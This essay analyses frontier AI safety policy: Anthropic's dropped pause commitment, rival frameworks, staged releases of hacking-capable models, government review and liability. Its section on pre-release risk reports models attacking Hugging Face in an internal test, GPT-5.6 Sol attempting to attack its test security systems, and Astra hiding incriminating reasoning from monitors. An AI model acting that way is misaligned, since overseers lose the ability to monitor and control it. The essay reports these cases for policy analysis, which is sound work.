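The company then has to check that the safeguards work. Anthropic already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and it set a goal of building an automated system that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards as all those outsiders combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

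Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to hold back its new model if these safeguards had been late. It finished them in time, so its commitment to hold the model back was not tested.

The higher threshold concerns a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

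### The promise to pause and its small print

The opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A reader could easily have taken this commitment as unconditional.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Ordinary competition could easily create that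 situation. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would also press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. The table shows the main changes.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are late | Pause training or release | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Tiers for two levels beyond current abilities | Measures for the next level only |
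| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds | The higher threshold only |
| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, plus public safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But it now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take, and says it can't commit to the second group on its own.

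### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Gan's model partly supports this argument, since one company's restraint brought only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, though even that was a substantial reduction in risk.

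The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and federal policy had turned towards competitiveness. It also expected that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

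Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause. They disliked the change at first but later accepted it. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its models. They preferred that the company drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

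They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a convincing warning because it would have been costly, and few people will react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high and then justifies the release. Rivals may also weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

The charge of a broken promise is fair in one sense. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic had failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. But nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model in breach of the old rule, because it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. Outsiders can't rely on a company's promise to give something up if the company can withdraw it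 when the time to do so approaches, and they have good reason to discount Anthropic's later promises too.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Some promises to delay survive in Appendix A of the policy, which makes them depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will soon have one, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
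| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or keeps its safety work secret. A developer feels the most pressure in that situation, which describes the industry in late 2026 fairly well.

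"Highly capable" here also refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that made biological weapons much easier to build would not by itself trigger either promise to delay.

The three promises are the same as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic added, in what it called a clarification, that it remains free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. A promise to consider pausing commits a company to very little, legally or practically.

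### A threshold that kept moving

Appendix A depends on the threshold for automated research, so how that threshold is defined matters a great deal. Until February 2026 there were two thresholds, and a model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked, and two weeks later it abolished that threshold.

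A model crosses the remaining threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a measure of capability normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

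In July Anthropic revised the definition again to exclude progress that is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such progress needn't lead to further acceleration, which the threshold is meant to catch. The reason is sensible, but the change made the threshold harder to cross just as the models approached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by 15 July.

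On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors, in an amended share filing, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The paper notes that the two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

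Appendix A may apply after the new finding, since it covers models that Anthropic will develop "imminently". But the promises to delay probably don't. They apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that OpenAI and others are well behind, or strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, and it is unlikely to have either. Anthropic has plans for this threshold, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for sabotage, but they don't require it to stop.

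### How other developers deal with careless rivals

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if a rival releases a model that reaches either level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

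Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a rival's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta's model arguably no longer uniquely enables it. A careless rival could therefore make the threshold stop applying before anyone has to decide on an exception.

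xAI used a number in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement, but the result depends on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to get round the safeguards.

In July 2025, China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework that sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. It calls for developers to suspend development or release in the red zone.

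To compare some of these rules, suppose a developer's model crosses a biological-weapons threshold, the extra safeguards are two months late, and a rival has just released a similar model without such safeguards.

| Policy | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It must wait, unless the rival's conduct amounts to an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | It may lower its requirements, but must press for regulation |
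| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its requirements if it meets its conditions, including staying stricter than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It must keep its existing protections, but has no clear duty to wait for the new ones |

The last row is uncertain because, as Williams and Freund observe, the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't carry out its own plan.

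### What a drafter has to choose

A fixed promise is the easiest to check and the most convincing to rivals. It is also the hardest to keep, so a drafter should use it only for safeguards the company could wait for even if no other company did. If the company privately expects to break the promise, its staff will feel pressure to find that no model has crossed the threshold.

Conditional promises can either loosen or tighten a company's requirements. OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may relax them if a rival is careless. Its duty to stay stricter than the rival prevents the two from loosening their requirements endlessly in response to each other, but if every company had the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them. In Appendix A, Anthropic starts with weaker requirements and adds to them if its competitors are careful. If everyone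 did that, each could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's approach resembles the exchange of restraint for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and likewise works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing.

A drafter can combine the two kinds by setting a minimum that applies whatever rivals do and making only the more expensive measures conditional. The fixed part might read: "We will not release a model that crosses this threshold until the safeguards listed below have passed the tests listed below." Anthropic's duty to maintain its biological safeguards comes close to this. The company promises protections at least as robust over time but leaves the details open.

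The policy also needs to name who can waive a rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This is a good rule because the people under the most pressure to launch can't accept the most tempting excuse on their own. It would be stronger if it covered every exception. The board must approve changes to the policy itself, but it only has to consult the trust about them.

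Publication makes waivers visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its case on misalignment into eight claims and lists their limitations, so a critic can challenge a particular claim. Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report, and it promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised this to all staff with regular clearance. But as Williams and Freund point out, the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove, and it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

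Anthropic handles its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Anyone checking whether a promise is legally binding therefore has to find which document it is in.

### Signs that a policy is bending

Every safety policy needs revising, and some revisions make it stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In May it lowered the level of harm in its threshold for new biological weapons from far worse than COVID-19 to roughly as bad. But the same revision raised the capability required to cross the threshold, because a model now has to be able to stand in for a rare specialist. It is therefore hard to tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross overall.

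Outsiders can often learn more from the timing of a change than from the company's explanation. They should look closely when a developer redefines a threshold as its models approach it, or narrows a safeguard just as it comes into force. In May 2025, for example, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that an insider who stole the model would hardly affect that danger.

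Another warning sign is a company replacing a specific requirement with a general one. Anthropic once listed the controls for future levels. It now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, while admitting that developers may disagree about what counts as one. A general standard can cover new dangers, but it is much harder to catch a company breaking it.

Small lapses are less worrying when the company reports them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests, which is believable.

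When a company revises its policy, it helps to ask what the old text would have required it to do in the next few months that the new text does not. If the revision removes an expensive duty, the company should have to explain why the duty was wrong, not merely inconvenient.

### Whether ownership helps

A policy may hold better if investors can't punish the company for following it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual governance arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders'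 profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Public shareholders therefore can't remove the board for delaying a profitable model. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the filing warns investors that they may have difficulty replacing directors and managers.

But shareholders are only one source of pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, which the company can't pay without enormous sales, no matter who elects the board. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The chief executive has a say at several points, since he helps propose changes to the policy, approves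 the risk reports and belongs to the founders' company.

Anthropic's trust already existed when the company dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, but the policy gave them only a right to be consulted. The structure lets Anthropic's leaders be careful if they want to be. To make them be careful when they don't want to, the trust would need the power to veto any weakening of safeguards and the willingness to use it.

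### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

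The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, AI safety researchers, and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some run their own AI companies. There were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale nevertheless raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

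Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three charges from the Center's announcement, including that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz, reading the filing three weeks earlier, had also concluded that self-improving AI was Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

Anthropic is also accused of quietly dropping its own commitments to pause. It did drop them, but it announced February's change and explained it at length. The word "quietly" better fits November's finding on automated research, which appeared in a share filing.

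The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei writes that the company has long advocated mandatory risk assessments, but a company can support one part of a bill and weaken another, so his account doesn't settle the matter. The Center's statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The Center singles out Anthropic because of the gap between its image and its conduct, and says that its rivals are racing too.

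Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay of 30 November. He acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the company had made many mistakes, but argued that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices. He said Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

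The same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So the company did hold models back after dropping its general promise to do so. But Amodei described the steps in his essay as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

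## Releasing a dangerous model in stages

A developer that holds a model back, as Anthropic began doing with its new advanced models in November 2026, can still give some people access. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few people and adds more as its evidence and the world's defences improve. This suits models that are good at hacking, because the skill that lets a criminal find a flaw in a program also lets the program's owner find and fix it, and whoever gets the model first has a head start.

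### From internal use to open weights

Most staged releases follow some or all of these steps.

| Step | What the developer learns | What it can take back | Who loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long tasks with real permissions | All access, but not damage already done | The company's own researchers, including those working on safety |
| Trusted partners | Whether skilled outsiders can do useful work with it | A partner's access, but not what the partner has learned | Organisations that defend important systems |
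| Paid access with safeguards | How customers try to get round the safeguards, and how often these block honest work | An account, or one ability | Small security teams and businesses |
| General access | Rare failures, and uses that nobody foresaw | The whole model, at the cost of disrupting everyone who relies on it | The public |
| Open weights | What independent researchers find when they study and change the model | Nothing | Researchers, and companies that don't want to depend on someone else's service |

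Staff and partners mostly mean well, so a month without incidents while only they have access is poor evidence of how well the safeguards will stop criminals. The developer only starts to find that out when strangers can buy access.

A developer can't recall published weights, and export controls can then help only at certain chokepoints (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer should therefore publish weights only if it would accept the worst-intentioned users keeping the model permanently.

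A developer can also release a model's abilities in stages, rather than releasing the whole model to one group of customers at a time. For example, everybody could use the model for writing and programming, while only vetted security teams get a version that will help them attack a network. Ordinary users then lose much less from the delay, but the public's safety depends on the safeguards on the version that everybody has.

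OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in stages in 2019 because the company was worried about fake news and spam. It published the weights of a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two graduate students had published a replica about the size of the full model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, so the delay may have been unnecessary, although nobody could have known that in February.

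### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a much more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave it to defenders instead.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network equipment maker Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use, and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software.

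The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these by the time Anthropic described them.

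On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

### What the defenders fixed

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

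It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.
- Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were serious.
- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws.
- The maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%.

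Anthropic expected many more patches soon because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It may also have missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. In a wider count from June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) found that maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws.

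Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Defenders seem to have lacked people to check and repair code more than they lacked access to the best model. So a developer that gives defenders a powerful model without paying for repairs will give them a smaller head start than it expects.

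In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could have published, without helping an attacker, the total number of flaws its partners had fixed. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. AISI's tests and Mozilla's results suggest otherwise, although Mozilla didn't run a controlled comparison.

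### A leak on the first day

The restrictions on Mythos Preview failed almost at once. A handful of users in a private online forum got into the model on 7 April and kept using it regularly, though not for hacking, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the group had the model before the US government's civilian cyber agency did.

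Nobody reported any damage. The users apparently had access to the model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But a hostile group could have gained access the same way. Adding partners gets more software repaired, but each new partner is another possible way in. If each partner has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak each month, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 5% with 50 partners and about 18% with 200.

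### How a similar model reached the public

Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but a successor did within about nine weeks. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely, and on 2 June it was still working on them. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of a new model, Claude Mythos 5. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5 itself.

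A week is a short time to go from lacking the necessary safeguards to relying on them, though Anthropic may simply have finished work that had been under way for months. An outside tester soon got past the safeguards. The US government forced both models offline three days after the launch, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for later models. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1, on general sale from 1 September, was the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Fable refused risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organisations. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners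 into it. Any qualifying security team can apply.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's stages were shorter. At the US government's request, it began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. About 20 partners got access, each with the government's approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI argued that this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that the public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

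Thirteen days is too short for much patching. OpenAI used the preview mainly to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of ordinary work. It had already used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work in many situations.

GPT-6 Astra required more caution. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the model having the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening the safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. Two days later it gave the model to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days",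 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The public therefore got the model itself only a few days after the first partners. OpenAI released the model's most advanced hacking abilities more slowly, starting with a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Everyone else got a version that refuses such work, with automatic monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

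Those safeguards could also halt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Even the short wait annoyed customers, and Altman apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

### The risk before release

Holding a model back from customers prevents them from misusing it, but a misaligned model can do harm before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Delaying a release doesn't reduce that risk if the company lets its staff use the model freely in the meantime.

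After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. In early August it also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, which in effect adds a step at the top of the table.

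In tests, Astra seemed less likely to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI would find it harder to notice if it did. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and less likely to incriminate itself there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

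### How much time a delay buys

A delay protects people only until someone else releases a similar model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leading developers usually have some time before that happens. Better chips and training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. For example, if training a model costs $1 billion and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could match it for about $330 million after one year and $37 million after three. More developers can then afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. But the same improvements let the richest developers do more with their own budgets, which it calls the performance effect. These developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability before others do.

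It is uncertain how long other companies will take to develop models like Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI seems to have needed less time. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. This suggests that the closest rival was not far behind, although one test can't show that two models are equally dangerous.

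The lag of open-weight models matters more, because criminals can strip out their safeguards. The research group Epoch AI put this lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, at about three months on average in October 2025. "Some months" is still a fair description in December 2026. Both estimates are of general ability, and the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that the leading Chinese models are at or near the frontier and that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of use among the top models on one large platform. They are popular partly because they are cheap, so their share of use is weak evidence of their ability.

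Defenders can use this time to repair software. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week, the share left after *n* weeks is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. The table compares this rate with a slower one of 2.5%.

| Time since defenders got the model | Flaws left at 10% a week | Flaws left at 2.5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 66% | 90% |
| 13 weeks | 25% | 72% |
| 26 weeks | 6% | 52% |

Glasswing's early open-source results look more like the right-hand column, since a rate of 2.5% would fix 14% of flaws in six weeks. The comparison is rough. Anthropic sent its reports over time, so maintainers had less than six weeks to act on many of them, but it also had not yet reported hundreds of confirmed flaws.

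At the faster rate, defenders fix fewer flaws each week. If there are 1,000 to begin with, they fix 100 in the first week and only 28 in the thirteenth. Customers lose about as much from the thirteenth week of delay as from the first, so at some point another week of delay is no longer worthwhile.

Staging a release helps even if a rival releases a similar model 13 weeks later, because the rival's customers can't exploit flaws that defenders have fixed by then. Critics who object that a rival may release such a model anyway have a stronger case against a long delay. Once a comparable model is freely available, a developer that keeps waiting loses sales and protects few people, unless its own model is still clearly more dangerous or its safeguards are unfinished. But releasing a model early can help rivals catch up sooner, because they can train their own models on its answers.

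### The government's 30 days

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers include the US government in a staged release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

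The government's 30 days come before the partner stage, so the public may wait considerably longer. If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then have the model for another 30, general release comes after 60. The law firm Fenwick makes this point in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and adds that the original proposal was for a 90-day review.

Officials soon became more involved in choosing partners. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, as reposted by ChinaTechNews). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

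The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information found that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

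### The letter that shut down two models

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the shutdown came three days after Fable 5's launch.

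In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can require a licence by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export.

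The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

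The public evidence doesn't show who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so its decision looks less like a consistent safety rule. It was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. But a partner had evidently got past safeguards that Anthropic had just judged good enough for public release. An extra week of hostile testing before the launch might have prevented the episode.

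The department later lifted the controls after assessing the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, customers had gone 19 days without Fable 5. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but doing so harms people who have built their work around it.

### Does this amount to licensing?

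The June order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. But for those 19 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models, and two weeks after the letter OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two events as proof that the order had made approval compulsory in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

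An article in Just Security argues that the government can't lawfully require permits under this order, because the order doesn't rely on any statute that allows them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be right, but it is little help to a company that wants to launch next week and also hopes to sell to the government. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer would need some courage to refuse a government request.

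The system works much like licensing for the largest American developers, but it lacks the published standards and defined process that a licence applicant could normally rely on. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should supply them. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous releases, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

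### Partners with an advantage

Early access is also worth money. A bank in Glasswing could repair its systems while its competitors waited, and one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Google and Microsoft, both launch partners, also develop AI models.

Keeping the government's review rules secret increases big companies' advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that officials previewed the rules with big companies but largely left out open-source developers. A small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to publish the framework.

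Developers can reduce the unfairness by choosing partners according to a published standard, such as how many people an attack on a candidate's systems would affect, and by letting partners use the model only for defence. Anthropic's expansion in June came close to this, and its October programme lets security teams apply directly. But a large company can apply and meet the security requirements more easily than a few volunteers who maintain widely used code. The developer could scan the volunteers' code itself, check the results and send a finished repair with each report.

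## Setting liability rules for catastrophic harm

A staged release makes serious harm less likely but can't rule it out. Liability law determines who pays after harm occurs, and a developer that expects to pay has a reason to take more care. In the United States and Britain, most of this law is tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them. Judges develop tort law largely case by case, and each American state has its own version, so it is hard to predict what a frontier developer would owe after a disaster.

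### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the computers fail, and a patient dies. If the family sues the model's developer, the liability rule the court applies determines what they have to prove.

| Rule | What the family must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this foreseeably caused the death | Most evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
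| Strict liability | The developer's activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the death | Courts rarely add activities to the list |
| Product liability | The model was a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the death | A court may treat software as a service |

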